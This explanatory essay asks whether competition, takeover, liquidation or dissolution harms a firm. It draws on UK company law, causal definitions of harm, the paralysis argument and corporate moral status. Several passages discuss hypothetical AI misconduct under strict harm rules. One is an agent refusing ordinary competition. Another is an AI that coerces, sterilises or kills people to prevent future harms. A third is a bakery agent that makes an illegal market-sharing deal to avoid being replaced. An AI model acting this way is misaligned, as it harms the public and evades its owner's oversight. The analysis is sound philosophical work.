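# Whether outcompeting, bankrupting or dissolving a firm counts as harming a person

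## What a firm is in law, and four ways it can lose or end

A firm, in the sense of a business organised as a company, is a person in law. It can own a building, borrow money, sign a lease and sue its landlord in its own name, and it can go on doing these things after its founders have all died. Lawyers call anything with these powers a legal person, and call a human being a natural person.

This matters when a rule protects "persons". Suppose a developer tells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, never to harm a person, and then puts it in charge of a shop. The agent will take customers from other shops, some of which may close. If a company is a person, and if losing customers or closing harms it, then the agent breaks the rule by running the shop well.

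One answer is that the firm itself is harmed. Another is that the harm falls only on the people behind the firm, namely its shareholders, workers and creditors (anyone it owes money to). A third is that there is harm, but nobody who loses to fair competition has a justified complaint. Choosing between these answers requires some knowledge of company law, because outcompeting, bankrupting and dissolving a firm are different events. British law distinguishes them clearly, and company law in most other countries is similar on the main points.

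### A person separate from its owners

In the United Kingdom a company begins when Companies House, the public registry, enters it on the register. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, registration makes the founders and any later members a single body with its own name. That body is distinct from its members, who own it (the shareholders, in a company with shares), and from its directors, who manage it. It remains the same company when its members change. The usual legal meaning of "person" includes companies. The Financial Conduct Authority's glossary entry *person*, based on the Interpretation Act 1978, covers companies and partnerships as well as human beings.

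Because a company is legally separate from its shareholders, it owns its own assets and owes its own debts. A shareholder in a bakery company does not own its ovens, and an unpaid flour merchant must claim against the company, not against the baker who founded it. Shareholders have limited liability, which means that if the company cannot pay its debts, they can lose only what they put into their shares plus anything they still owe on them. Someone who holds 100 shares of £1 each and has paid 40p on each can be asked for at most another £60, however much the company owes.

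In the leading case, a bootmaker named Aron Salomon sold his business in Whitechapel, London, in 1892 to a company whose only shareholders were himself, his wife and five of their children. He held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares. The company also gave him £10,000 of debentures, which are loans secured on a company's assets. Then the boot trade slumped, strikes broke out, and the public bodies that had provided most of Salomon's profit split their contracts among several firms. The company went into liquidation. The sale of its assets repaid a lender who had taken over the debentures as security, but left nothing for the unsecured creditors, who had no claim on any particular asset.

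The liquidator, the official in charge of selling the company's assets, eventually argued that Salomon should cover its debts himself, since the company was only Salomon under another name. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal held Salomon liable. The House of Lords reversed them in *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd* (1896). Lord Macnaghten held that a company is "at law a different person altogether" from the people who set it up, even if the same people run the business and take the profits as before. He had some sympathy for the creditors, but they had known they were dealing with a company.

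Lord Sumption, in a 2013 judgment quoted in Mondaq's *Prest v. Petrodel*, accepted that a company's separate legal personality is in a sense a fiction, but added that "the fiction is the whole foundation of English company and insolvency law". Courts occasionally disregard that separate personality, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The UK Supreme Court, in its summary of the same case, confined this to a small group of cases in which someone abuses a company's separate status to evade or frustrate the law, and even then a court may only take away the advantage gained. All these judges were deciding who owed money or owned property, not whether a company can be hurt.

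### Losing customers, and losing control

When a rival wins a company's customers, neither the rival nor the customers do anything to the company in a legal sense. The company loses sales it hoped to make, and perhaps much of its value, but it never owned its customers. On the day they leave, it still has the same assets, contracts and debts. It still exists, and may do so for a long time. It can shrink, cut its prices, move into another trade or earn less. Companies House keeps companies on its register even if they do no business, although the registrar may remove one that appears to have stopped operating.

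In a hostile takeover, a bidder seeks control of a company whose board refuses to recommend a deal. The bidder offers to buy shares directly from the shareholders, usually at more than the market price, and each shareholder decides whether to sell. Once the bidder holds more than half of the votes, it can remove the directors and appoint its own. Most targets are publicly traded companies, since the directors of a small private company can often refuse to register a buyer as a shareholder.

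A takeover is called hostile when the company's board opposes it. The shareholders may be delighted, and they receive the purchase price, not the company. The company loses its old board, its independence and perhaps its plans. It keeps its property, debts and contracts, including those with its staff, because it is the same legal person under new owners. It usually survives as a subsidiary, a company that another company controls. The new owner can close it later, but that takes a further decision and a different procedure.

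### Insolvency and liquidation

Insolvency is a condition: the company cannot pay its debts. Liquidation, also called winding up, is a procedure in which a liquidator takes control, sells the assets and pays the claimants in a fixed legal order, with shareholders last. The two often go together, but either can occur without the other. The British government's guide *Liquidate your limited company* distinguishes three kinds:

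- In a creditors' voluntary liquidation the company cannot pay its debts. Its shareholders resolve to wind it up, and the creditors take part.
- In a compulsory liquidation the company cannot pay and a court orders the winding up, often because an unpaid creditor has asked for it.
- In a members' voluntary liquidation the company can pay everyone in full, and its shareholders want to close it anyway.

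In all of them the company stops trading and stops employing people. The directors lose control of it, and the liquidator turns its assets into money for the claimants. But the company still exists at this stage. Salomon's company was in liquidation throughout the litigation, and under its liquidator it pursued its own majority shareholder up to the House of Lords.

Some insolvent companies avoid liquidation. In an administration, an insolvency practitioner takes over and tries to rescue the company or to get a better price for its business than a quick sale would bring. In a company voluntary arrangement, the creditors agree to accept late or partial payment and the company carries on. Neither is common. The Gazette's *Company insolvency statistics* (2026) reports 1,931 company insolvencies in England and Wales in July 2026, of which 1,785 were liquidations, 124 administrations and 22 voluntary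 arrangements. An administration may still end with the business sold and the company closed, so some of those 124 companies may not have survived.

Insolvency of any kind is also fairly rare in a given year. One company in 193 in England and Wales entered a formal insolvency procedure in the twelve months to January 2026 (Bendle 2026, *Company Insolvency Statistics January 2026*). The rate was more than twice as high at its peak in the 2008–09 recession.

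### Dissolution

Dissolution is the legal act that ends a company's existence, and there are several ways to reach it.

Companies are most commonly dissolved voluntarily, when the directors, or a majority of them, apply to have the company struck off the register. According to *54. Dissolved companies*, the government's guidance for officials who handle insolvencies, they may not apply if the company has traded or changed its name in the previous three months, or if formal insolvency proceedings are under way. Within seven days of applying, they must send a copy of the application to every member, creditor and employee, among others. The registrar then publishes a notice and waits for objections. If no one shows a reason to stop, the registrar strikes the company off and publishes a second notice, which dissolves it.

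The administrative route starts when the registrar suspects that a company is no longer operating, for example because it has filed no accounts or has no directors left. The registrar writes to the company twice, publishes a warning and, if there is no response, strikes it off the register. Most companies struck off this way have already been abandoned.

A company that has been through liquidation is dissolved, without an application, three months after the registrar records that the winding up is complete. A court can start this process by ordering the liquidation. In some American states, a judge may also dissolve a company outright for severe and continual crimes, but this remedy is rare, according to H2O's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), part of an open legal casebook.

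However it is dissolved, a company loses everything, including its capacity to own things. Any property it still held passes to the Crown, or to one of two royal duchies, as ownerless goods. Unlike a human death, dissolution can be reversed. Former directors, members and creditors can apply to have the company restored, generally within six years, and somebody with a personal injury claim can apply at any time. Once restored, the company counts in law as never having been dissolved. Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK* (2026) records 1,642 restorations between April and June 2026.

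The same figures show that the end of a company is only loosely tied to failure in the market. Of the 156,515 companies dissolved in that quarter, 80,643 were dissolved voluntarily, 67,815 by the registrar, and only 8,057, about one in nineteen, after liquidation. The companies dissolved voluntarily were not necessarily all healthy, since the statistics do not record motives and many of those businesses may have gradually declined or never started.

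Members' voluntary liquidations are better evidence, because the directors must formally declare that the company can pay all its debts, with interest, within twelve months. According to the official guide *Liquidate a company you do not want to run anymore*, members can choose to end a solvent company this way because the owner wants to retire or nobody else in the family will take the business on. Companies House's *Companies register activities April 2024 to March 2025* (2025) recorded 12,579 such liquidations in the year, about half the number of liquidations of insolvent companies (24,229).

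### Harm, wrong, constraint and protected class

Company law determines what happens to a firm, but whether any of it should count against whoever caused it is a moral question. Asking that question properly requires four terms.

To **harm** someone is to make them worse off in their interests than a stated baseline, the state of affairs chosen for comparison. A cyclist who knocks down a pedestrian and breaks her wrist harms her, because her wrist would not have broken if he had braked. The baseline has to be stated because whether someone has been harmed can depend on it. A patient in more pain in June than in May is worse off than she was, but may be much better off than she would have been without her treatment.

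A **wrong** is conduct that gives a particular party a justified complaint, whether or not it harms them. If a man borrows his neighbour's car without asking and returns it clean, with a full tank, before she notices, she has a justified complaint even though she has lost nothing.

A **constraint** is a rule that forbids a kind of act even when breaking it would do more good. A nurse may not take blood from a patient who refuses, even if the blood would save two other patients. If the developer tells an agent never to harm a person and means "never", that instruction is a constraint, so the agent may not harm one person even to bring a larger benefit to others.

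The **protected class** of a constraint is the set of beings or organizations that it forbids the agent to harm. If a park requires owners to stop their dogs from hurting visitors, the protected class includes the visitors but not the squirrels. A rule against harming persons protects natural persons. Whether it also protects companies depends on what its author meant by "person", and the legal definition would include them.

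### Harbour Bakery Ltd

Harbour Bakery Ltd, an invented company with 12 employees, illustrates these terms. Before its troubles begin, its shares are worth £200,000. It owes £350,000, of which £300,000 is due to its bank and £50,000 to its suppliers. All the debt is unsecured, so neither the bank nor any supplier has first claim on the ovens.

An AI agent runs a rival bakery, which starts to sell bread 20% cheaper, and Harbour's customers go there instead. Harbour's income falls until it can no longer pay its debts. The company goes into liquidation, the 12 employees lose their jobs, a liquidator sells what the company owns, and the company is then dissolved. The shareholders, the bank, the suppliers and the employees all lose something, though not equally. Nobody bid for Harbour's shares, and the rival never dealt with the company.

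## Why a rule against harming persons would forbid ordinary business

Harbour's rival did what shops ordinarily do: it offered people bread at a lower price. But suppose its owner had told the AI agent in charge never to harm a person. The following argument would then apply:

1. The agent must never harm a person.
2. A firm is a person.
3. Taking a firm's customers makes it worse off, and so harms it.
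4. An agent that competes with other firms will take some of their customers.
5. Therefore the agent must not compete with other firms.

Such a rule is over-broad, meaning that it forbids much that its author never meant to forbid. It would restrict more than price competition. If ending a company also counts as harming it, an agent that collects debts for a flour merchant could not ask a court to wind up a bakery that will not pay. An agent that does the paperwork for a retiring couple could not apply to strike their own company off the register.

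The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks that an AI agent may run a shop has to reject one of them. Those who think that harm falls only on the people behind a firm reject premise 2, at least in the sense that matters here. They agree that a company can own an oven, but deny that a rule against harm should protect the company. Those who think that a firm itself can suffer harm accept premises 2 and 3, so they have to weaken premise 1 and let the agent do some harm. One way is to forbid the agent to wrong people rather than to harm them, which would permit competition on the view that losing to a competitor is no wrong. Some would reject premise 3 and deny that losing to a fair competitor is a harm. Premise 4 is harder to reject, because although a new shop in a growing town may find customers that nobody else had, few shops could survive on those customers alone.

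### Taking firms out of the rule

The simplest fix is to have the rule protect only natural persons, leaving the agent free to treat companies as it likes. This answers the argument above, but a very similar argument applies to the narrower rule.

Many bakers are sole traders. A sole trader owns her ovens and owes her debts personally, so a rival that takes her customers makes a person worse off directly. If her business fails, her creditors can pursue her savings, whereas a shareholder in Harbour can lose little more than the value of the shares.

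The amended rule would still forbid the agent to compete with Harbour. If Harbour's shareholders are a family, natural persons have lost shares worth £200,000. The 12 employees have lost their jobs, and some of the unpaid suppliers may be sole traders, who are also natural persons. Premise 3 needs only a small change: taking a firm's customers makes some natural persons worse off, and so harms them. The amended rule would apply even when no business loses out, such as when an agent helps someone write a better job application and so makes the runner-up worse off.

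Whoever the rule protects, then, a lot depends on the words "worse off", which mean little without a baseline.

### Two formal definitions of harm

Two groups of researchers have tried to define harm precisely enough for an AI system to use. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from a common view in philosophy, that an act harms someone if she would have been better off without it. The paper gives the example of a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both result in 80% of patients surviving, but the first treatment kills nobody, while half of the patients killed by the second would have recovered without it. Survival rates don't show this difference, so one has to ask what would have happened to the same patients without treatment.

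When the possible outcomes form a list, their definition is:

h(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

Here h is the amount of harm, and Σ means that one adds up the terms for every outcome y′ that might have happened instead. The other symbols are:

- a is what the agent did, and ā is the default action, the one chosen for comparison.
- x is the context, meaning facts that the agent's action does not affect.
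- y is the outcome that actually followed.
- M is a causal model, a set of equations that fix the value of each variable from its causes and from chance.
- Y(ā) is the outcome of the default action, so the term beginning with P is the probability that y′ would have followed from that action, given what did happen.
- U measures how well off the person in question is.
- max{0, …} turns negative numbers into zero, so that cases in which she would have been worse off do not cancel the harm. They go into a separate measure of benefit.

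For Harbour's shareholders, U can be the value of their shares in pounds. The agent opened a cheaper bakery (a) and the shares became worthless (y). If the default action is to stay out of the trade, and Harbour would certainly have carried on as before, the harm is £200,000 − £0 = £200,000. If Harbour had a 30% chance of failing anyway, the harm falls to 0.7 × £200,000 = £140,000.

Choosing a different default action can change the answer. Richens and colleagues suggest comparing a negligent doctor's actions with standard clinical practice. The equivalent for a shop might be normal, lawful trading. If the agent did exactly that, its action a is the same as the default action ā, so the harm is zero however much the shareholders lost.

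Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, regard this feature as a mistake. A doctor may follow the guidelines and prescribe a drug to which the patient turns out to be violently allergic. They think that the doctor has clearly harmed the patient, even though she did what the default required. Their own definition replaces the default action with a default utility, d, which is a level of well-being. An action X = x harms a person if two conditions hold:

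- H1: u(O = o) < d
- H2: X = x rather than X = x′ causes O = o rather than O = o′, and u(O = o) < u(O = o′)

X is the choice that the agent faced, x is the option it took and x′ is another option. O is the outcome, o is what actually happened and o′ is an alternative. The function u gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and d is the default utility on the same scale. A person is harmed if she ended up below the default and the agent's choice caused her to end up there instead of somewhere better. Strict harm also requires H3, that the other option would not have left her even worse off. These conditions determine only whether someone was harmed, and a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), deals with how much.

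Suppose the shareholders have a utility of 1 if their shares keep their value and 0 if the shares become worthless. H2 holds because the rival's cheap bread caused the loss. Whether H1 holds depends on the default, d. If d is the utility they would have had without the rival, it is 1, and the rival has harmed them. If d is only the utility they have a right to keep against competitors, it is 0, because fair competition is allowed to leave them with nothing. A competitor may not burn down the bakery but may take all its customers. H1 then fails, and the rival has not harmed them.

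### Choosing the baseline

Whether the £200,000 is a harm therefore depends on a number that somebody has to choose. Beckers and colleagues offer no general recipe for choosing it, but they give examples. If Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, he has not harmed Robin, who had no reason to expect any. But if Batman is a professional golfer who has bought clubs for Robin, his caddie, at the start of every season, the default is that Robin gets his clubs, and Batman harms him by keeping them. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

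These examples don't clearly settle Harbour's case. Robin the caddie has no contract for the clubs, but a long habit is enough to raise the baseline. Harbour's shareholders can also appeal to habit if the same people have come in for bread every morning for years. They have lost £200,000 if reasonable expectation sets the baseline, but nothing if rights set it.

Some philosophers define harm without reference to rights. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, argues that an act which sets back someone's interests harms her whether or not it was faulty or violated her rights. Fault and rights matter afterwards, when deciding blame and compensation. Perry uses a historical baseline, on which a person suffers harm only if some relevant interest of hers is worse off than it was before. *What it means for an event to harm* also defends a historical baseline. Unruh combines one with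 a second test, under which a person also suffers harm if her well-being is negative, whatever it was before. Harbour's shareholders had £200,000 in shares and now do not, so a historical baseline makes it hard to deny that they have suffered harm.

A historical rule would give the agent a little more freedom, though. It would let the agent win customers that Harbour never had, but not the ones Harbour already has. Suppose Harbour was about to expand into the next town and the rival got there first. Harbour's sales are lower than they would have been, but no lower than before. One of Perry's main reasons for rejecting a purely counterfactual test is that he thinks it cannot distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit her. Even this freedom is uncertain, because Perry counts losing a valuable opportunity as a harm in some cases.

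Competitive markets also raise a problem about causation. Suppose a supermarket would have opened on the same street and taken the same customers if the agent had stayed out. The formula in *Counterfactual harm* then gives a harm of zero, because the shares would have become worthless anyway. If the supermarket had opened first, its managers could have argued that the agent would have taken the customers instead. Perry discusses a fire that burns down a house and uses up the fuel in the path of a second fire, which would otherwise have reached the house at the same moment. He finds it indisputable that whoever lit the first fire harmed the owner. The bakery case also counts as harm under H2, which lets us hold fixed the fact that the supermarket took no customers.

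Richens and colleagues handle such cases with a more elaborate version of their definition that follows particular causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that this version gives no principled way to choose the paths. Richens and colleagues reply that Beckers and colleagues' own definition counts harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute except in simple models. Beckers and colleagues concede that the computation is hard in general, but expect the models to be small in practice. That expectation is reasonable for one car and one driver, but less so for a town with dozens of shops and thousands of customers.

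### The paralysis argument

The choice of baseline matters outside business too, because a strict ban on causing harm may forbid nearly everything. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) begins with a drive to the supermarket to buy milk. The driver slightly delays some people and speeds others up. Some of them were going to conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg, so there is a real chance that a different child will exist because of the drive. That child will grow up, delay other people or speed them up, and perhaps have children too. Some of the people who exist because of the drive will cause fatal accidents, and others will prevent them. Eventually the deaths caused and the deaths prevented could each run into the thousands or even millions.

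Two popular moral principles turn this into a reason to stay at home. The first is that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it, and the second is that they are also stronger than reasons to provide benefits of the same size. So the lives the drive saves do not make up for the deaths it causes, while someone who stays at home merely allows whatever deaths occur.

MacAskill and Mogensen compare the driver to someone who can win a dollar by rolling a pair of magic dice that save a life if the total is low and kill somebody if it is high. Anyone who accepts the two principles should refuse to roll, and by the same reasoning should do as little as possible in life. They find this conclusion absurd, and think it shows that some part of the moral views that lead to it must be changed or given up.

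One reply comes from the philosopher James Lenman, who holds that effects nobody could foresee are normally irrelevant to whether an act is right. MacAskill and Mogensen, who consider this reply among several, answer that there is no sensible threshold for ignoring a probability, since one small enough to ignore when one life is at stake may be far too large to ignore when a million are. Even if Lenman is right, his view doesn't help an agent that opens a bakery next door to Harbour, because the agent can easily foresee who will lose customers.

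Another reply is that the drive makes nobody worse off in expectation, because it is as likely to help any given person as to hurt her. MacAskill and Mogensen respond with the example of an ambulance that automatically runs over a pedestrian whenever this would save more than one patient on board. They think it would be wrong for a town to use such an ambulance, even if it gave everyone there a better chance of survival.

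D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, prefers a related answer from Charlotte Unruh (2023), that if an act increases nobody's risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. This seems the most promising of the replies. Under it, a rule against harming persons would permit driving to the supermarket but not opening one, because a new supermarket increases the risk of loss for every grocer nearby.

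A shop might do better to reply that people do not "do" harm when it comes about through somebody else's free choice. Harbour lost its customers because they decided to buy their bread elsewhere. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this reply using the example of an arms trader who could sell weapons to a brutal dictator. The trader should refuse, even though the dictator would choose to use the weapons and would buy them from someone else if refused. The example is convincing, but it does not show that other people's choices never matter. The dictator uses the weapons to murder people, whereas someone who buys cheaper bread does nothing wrong, so the rival bakery has no part in any wrongdoing.

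MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution is to devote one's life to improving the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. Such work might do enough good to offset the unforeseen harms, but few bakeries or other ordinary businesses do work of this kind.

An agent that already runs a shop may harm people even by doing nothing. If it stops selling bread, its staff lose their jobs and its suppliers lose a customer. Philosophers could argue about whether this is doing harm or allowing it. MacAskill and Mogensen admit that staying still is sometimes a way of doing harm, as when an earthquake throws one person on top of another, who will suffocate unless the person on top moves.

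### What an agent might do instead of stopping

D'Alessandro argues that an AI with strict rules against harm could be worse than a paralysed agent, which would be useless but harmless. He distinguishes an AI that follows plausible moral rules from a safe one, which does not "unduly" harm or endanger people. He includes "unduly" because he thinks an AI that could never cause any harm might be unable to do anything. A ban on every act with some chance of serious harm has this result, since almost every act has some chance. A ban that applies only above a certain level of risk lets the AI act, but when every option is above that level, it gives the AI no reason to choose a thousand deaths over human extinction.

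D'Alessandro worries mainly about rules that give harms much more weight than benefits. Every new person will suffer and cause some suffering, so an AI with such rules might conclude that humans should stop having children. If it expected people to use it to help create many more lives, it might try to talk people out of reproducing, or even sterilise or kill them, to avoid what it regarded as a greater wrong later.

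A referee suggested that such an AI might switch itself off. D'Alessandro replies that developers might have made it unable to do so, perhaps because an earlier system kept shutting down, and it would then take the next best option. Another common view is that rules against harm are agent-relative, so each agent must avoid doing harm itself but need not stop others. D'Alessandro accepts that this would prevent the AI from policing human behaviour, but argues that it might still act now to prevent its own future violations. That depends on whether it would regard its later versions as itself, or at least as its responsibility, which he finds plausible but not certain.

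The extinction scenario requires an extremely capable AI that follows its principles without the common sense and social pressure that restrain most humans, but the commercial equivalent requires much less. Suppose an agent running a bakery may not take its rivals' customers, and its owner will replace it if it stops trading. It could agree with the other bakeries on who will serve which streets. No bakery would then lose a customer, but such agreements are illegal in most countries because they keep prices high. Under a historical baseline, the cost to bread buyers might not even count as harm, since they would go on paying what they had always paid. D'Alessandro agreed that powerful AI may be prone to rules-lawyering after a reader of an earlier draft raised the danger.

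D'Alessandro considers some gentler rules, one of which would count a harm as, for instance, twice as important as a benefit of the same size. Richens and colleagues' formula, V = U − λh, can do this. V is the score the agent tries to maximise, and λ (lambda) is its aversion to harm. If λ is 1, every pound of harm counts double. The formula concerns one person, but if one extends it by adding up gains and losses across a town, the rival could open only if cheaper bread was worth at least £400,000 to other people, twice what Harbour's shareholders would lose. (This ignores the workers and creditors, whose losses would raise the figure.) Such a rule would allow some competition, but it is no longer a constraint, because a large enough benefit could justify any harm. D'Alessandro similarly objects that the closer the two weights are, the more the theory resembles consequentialism, which judges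 acts by their results.

Another option, from libertarian philosophy, is to forbid interference with people and their property instead of forbidding harm. An agent with this rule could compete freely, because Harbour never owned its customers. D'Alessandro thinks this approach may avoid some of the problems with other theories, but mentions the familiar objection that it seems to allow a monopolist to take all of a scarce resource that others need. For example, the agent could buy all the flour in the county and leave the other bakers with none.

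## The view that a firm itself can be harmed

Some philosophers think a company can have interests of its own. They would say that when Harbour Bakery fails, the company itself is harmed, along with its shareholders, creditors and workers. If they are right, an agent with a rule against harming persons might have to consider the company's interests even when no human ends up worse off.

This is a minority view. Most philosophers who accept that companies can act think a company can be a moral agent, which can have duties and deserve blame, but not a moral patient, whose interests count morally for its own sake. On their view, an oil company can be to blame for a spill, but nobody owes it anything apart from what they owe to people. The minority reply that the reasons for calling a company an agent are also reasons for calling it a patient.

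### Companies as agents

In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that a company can act intentionally. Every company has an internal decision structure, made up of the offices and procedures that determine who decides what. Silver (2018), in *Can a Corporation be Worthy of Moral Consideration?*, says French used this structure to explain when an employee's action counts as an intentional act of the company. For example, Harbour has ordered flour if its buyer orders it within her budget, but Harbour has not ordered a sofa if she orders one for herself.

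In *Zombies Incorporated*, Leffler connects French's idea with a common theory of action, on which someone acts on a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Harbour's business plan might commit it to selling more bread, and its board might conclude that commuters would buy some if the shop opened at six. If the company then opens the shop at six, it has acted on that desire and belief. French concluded that companies were moral persons as well as legal ones, though he later gave up the original version of this view.

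Later writers mostly rely on functionalism, which defines a mental state by what it does. A desire, for example, is a state that sets a goal and combines with beliefs to produce action. Collins explains in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights* that a company's committees and reporting lines can produce states of this kind, including some that no member shares. Suppose Harbour has three directors and will buy a second oven if the board agrees that demand will grow, that the bank will lend the money and that the oven will fit. Each director doubts a different point, so every point passes by two votes to one and Harbour buys the oven, although all three directors think the purchase is a mistake.

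This makes it hard to treat the decision as shorthand for what the directors wanted. But agency in this sense does not require much. Few people would worry about harming a simple robot that rolls around a table setting cylinders upright, yet Collins notes that Christian List and Philip Pettit, two leading defenders of group agency, also apply their account to such a robot.

### From agency to moral status

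Silver argues that anyone who accepts corporate agency should accept that companies can have moral status. The argument does not apply to those who see a company as only an association of people or a set of contracts. Silver considers five accounts of what gives a being moral status and argues that companies can satisfy all of them.

The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor held the least demanding view, that anything with a good of its own, including plants and microbes, deserves some respect. Silver thinks it obvious that things can go well or badly for a company. Earning more than it spends and gaining market share are good for it, while heavy debts and desperate acquisitions are bad.

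Critics could say that these things are good only for the people involved with the company. Silver replies that a project may pay off long after all the current shareholders, employees and customers have gone. This shows that a company's good can differ from that of its present members, but not that the company can benefit when no person does, because somebody will own the shares when the profits arrive.

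An account based on Kant requires the ability to deliberate and to set one's own ends. If Harbour's board procedure is a form of reasoning, it is hard to deny that Harbour can do both. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska requires the capacity to care, which she thinks involves emotions such as joy, fear and grief. Silver admits that companies do not seem joyful when their share price rises, but suggests that judgements about value could take the place of emotions. A company that hires and invests according to a fixed set of values might then count as caring about them.

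Critics of corporate moral status usually say that it depends on sentience, the ability to feel pleasure and pain. Silver points out that companies react to setbacks, for instance with layoffs, and to successes. For example, a company that wins a good-employer award may hang the plaque in its lobby and buy its staff champagne. A strict functionalist, who thinks that being in pain is just having a state that works like pain, might have to accept that companies can feel pain.

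The natural reply is that burning one's hand also feels like something, and only a conscious being can feel it. Silver responds mainly that nobody knows that companies are not conscious. On this view, people assume that others are conscious because others resemble them, but companies are so different from people that we might not notice if they were conscious. If we wrongly assume that they are not, we may be mistreating a whole class of beings.

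Leffler responds that giving companies the moral standing of humans is risky too, since it could harm people and animals. He also thinks that being very unlike us is evidence against having a mind, which is one reason nobody attributes experiences to rocks. That seems a good answer to Silver on consciousness. It doesn't address the less demanding accounts, but a company that deserves respect on the same grounds as a microbe may not deserve much. Silver accepts that the ends of a rhododendron count for less than those of a beloved relative.

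### Preferences instead of feelings

In *Do Corporations Deserve Moral Consideration?*, Vaidya (2025) agrees with Silver that companies have moral standing, but denies that sentience is the reason. He argues that consciousness matters less morally than sentience theorists claim, and that moral standing comes from computational intelligence tied to preferences. He considers companies to be intelligent systems with preferences.

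This approach avoids having to find out whether a company has experiences, since its preferences are recorded in its plans and minutes. It also covers many other things. Vaidya and Menon (2026), in *The In(significance) of Sentience*, apply a similar approach to everything from microbes to machines. On their view, intelligence gives a being some standing, and capacities such as sentience or rationality determine how much. Harbour would then have some standing, and so might the AI agent that took its customers.

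Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, takes a position between the two camps. He thinks a being can matter for its own sake without being able to feel pleasure or suffering, but not without the capacity for consciousness. He and Vaidya therefore disagree about whether a preference matters if nobody is there to experience anything. Suppose all of Harbour's staff have left, but its business plan still sets a target of three shops. Opening them would satisfy the company's preference, yet it is hard to believe that this would benefit Harbour in a way anyone should care about. A defender of the preference view could answer that this intuition assumes consciousness is what counts. That is fair, but the defender still needs a positive reason to care about the three shops.

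### What would be good for a firm

If a company does have interests, whether the four events harm it depends on what those interests are. The main candidates are its survival, its assets and profits, and its purpose.

| Event | If survival is its good | If assets and profits are its good | If its purpose is its good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing customers | No harm unless it leads to the company's end | Harm | Depends on the purpose |
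| Hostile takeover | No harm, since the same company carries on | Depends on what the new owner does | Harm if the new board drops the purpose |
| Liquidation | No harm yet, but the end is near | Harm if it destroys value or future profits | Harm unless the company has achieved its purpose |
| Dissolution | Harm, even if the owners wanted it | Little further harm if nothing is left | Harm only if it ends unfinished work |

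If a firm's interest is in survival, strange results follow. An agent could take half of Harbour's customers without harming Harbour, but an agent that helped a retired couple close a company they no longer needed would do that company the gravest harm. Silver doubts that companies value their own existence. He says they do not fear death, and may act quickly to be acquired and broken up for a high enough price. He thinks this may partly explain why most people see nothing wrong with dissolving a company.

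Silver suggests that companies may instead value the security of their assets and their ability to return profits to shareholders. This fits how business people talk, and it implies that ordinary competition clearly harms firms, since a rival that cuts its prices reduces Harbour's profits. A solvent liquidation that pays the shareholders well might even count as a success. But if profits are good for a company because it can pay them to its shareholders, the harm looks derivative, meaning that the firm is harmed only because people connected with it are harmed.

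If a company's good is to fulfil its purpose, then what harms it depends on how that purpose is described. A rival that sells bread for 20% less helps achieve Harbour's purpose if Harbour exists to provide the town with cheap bread, but does it serious harm if it exists to keep a family business going. A company formed to build one bridge no longer needs to exist once the bridge is open.

The company's own preferences do not settle which description is right, because other people can change them. In a hostile takeover, the board's opposition may, on French's account, count as the company's own. Once the bidder has appointed new directors, the company will probably approve of the takeover through the same decision structure. It then has no complaint, but only because the bidder has replaced the people who would have made it. Voluntary dissolution is an easier case, since the directors apply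 for it and the company has, in a sense, chosen to end.

In *Group agents and moral status*, Lovett and Riedener give an example that is harder for defenders of corporate agency to accept. A private equity firm buys a business and dissolves it to sell off the parts. If the business is an agent that deserves respect, the buyer has surely treated it as a mere means of making money, which Kant thought nobody may do to a person. Lovett and Riedener do not think companies have moral status, so for them the example counts against basing moral status on agency.

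### What courts compensate companies for

Courts can compensate a company without deciding what is good for it. Because a company owns its property, it can sue for its own losses and keep the money. *Blurring the line between natural and legal persons in a company's compensation* (Ward, 2024) describes a French property company whose castle the authorities seized in 2002 because they suspected it was bought with the proceeds of crime. Squatters, looters and vandals damaged the castle while the state held it. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights awarded the company €2,000,000 for its financial loss and €10,000 for non-financial harm.

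The smaller award is more surprising, because non-financial damages usually compensate for things like mental or physical suffering. The leading precedent is the European Court of Human Rights' *Comingersoll S.A. v. Portugal* (2000). Comingersoll, a Portuguese company, went to court in October 1982 to recover a debt of 6.8 million escudos (about €34,000), and the case was still unresolved more than seventeen years later. The Court held that Portugal had violated the right to a hearing within a reasonable time. Portugal argued that non-financial damages for slow proceedings compensate for anxiety and mental stress, which only natural persons can feel. The Court still awarded the company 1.5 million escudos (about €7,500).

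The court listed several things to take into account: the company's reputation, uncertainty in its planning, disruption to its management and, "albeit to a lesser degree", the anxiety and inconvenience of its managers. If such an award is really for harm to the company, it should stand even if the managers felt nothing. Judge Rozakis, joined by three of the other sixteen judges, thought this one would. He agreed with the award but objected to counting the managers' feelings, because he saw a company as "an independent living organism" with its own reputation and rights. The majority did not indicate how much of the 1.5 million escudos was for the managers' anxiety and inconvenience.

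Ward finds the same confusion in the castle case, where the Court mentioned the inconvenience to the company's administrators and pointed out that they were natural persons. Elsewhere the Court distinguishes a company's interests from those of the people behind it. It refused to hear a Finnish magazine editor's complaint about restrictions on what the magazine could publish because they affected only the companies' interests, even though he chaired the publishing company's board and was one of its two shareholders. In other cases the Court has referred to a company's "distress" or its "feelings of helplessness and frustration", terms that Ward considers unsuitable for a legal person.

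Recent practice has not settled this. In *Theo National Construct S.R.L. v. the Republic of Moldova* (2026), a company asked the European Court of Human Rights to award it €35,000 for its management's distress and the disruption of its plans in Romania. The Court awarded €6,000 in a single sentence, without saying which of these it was for.

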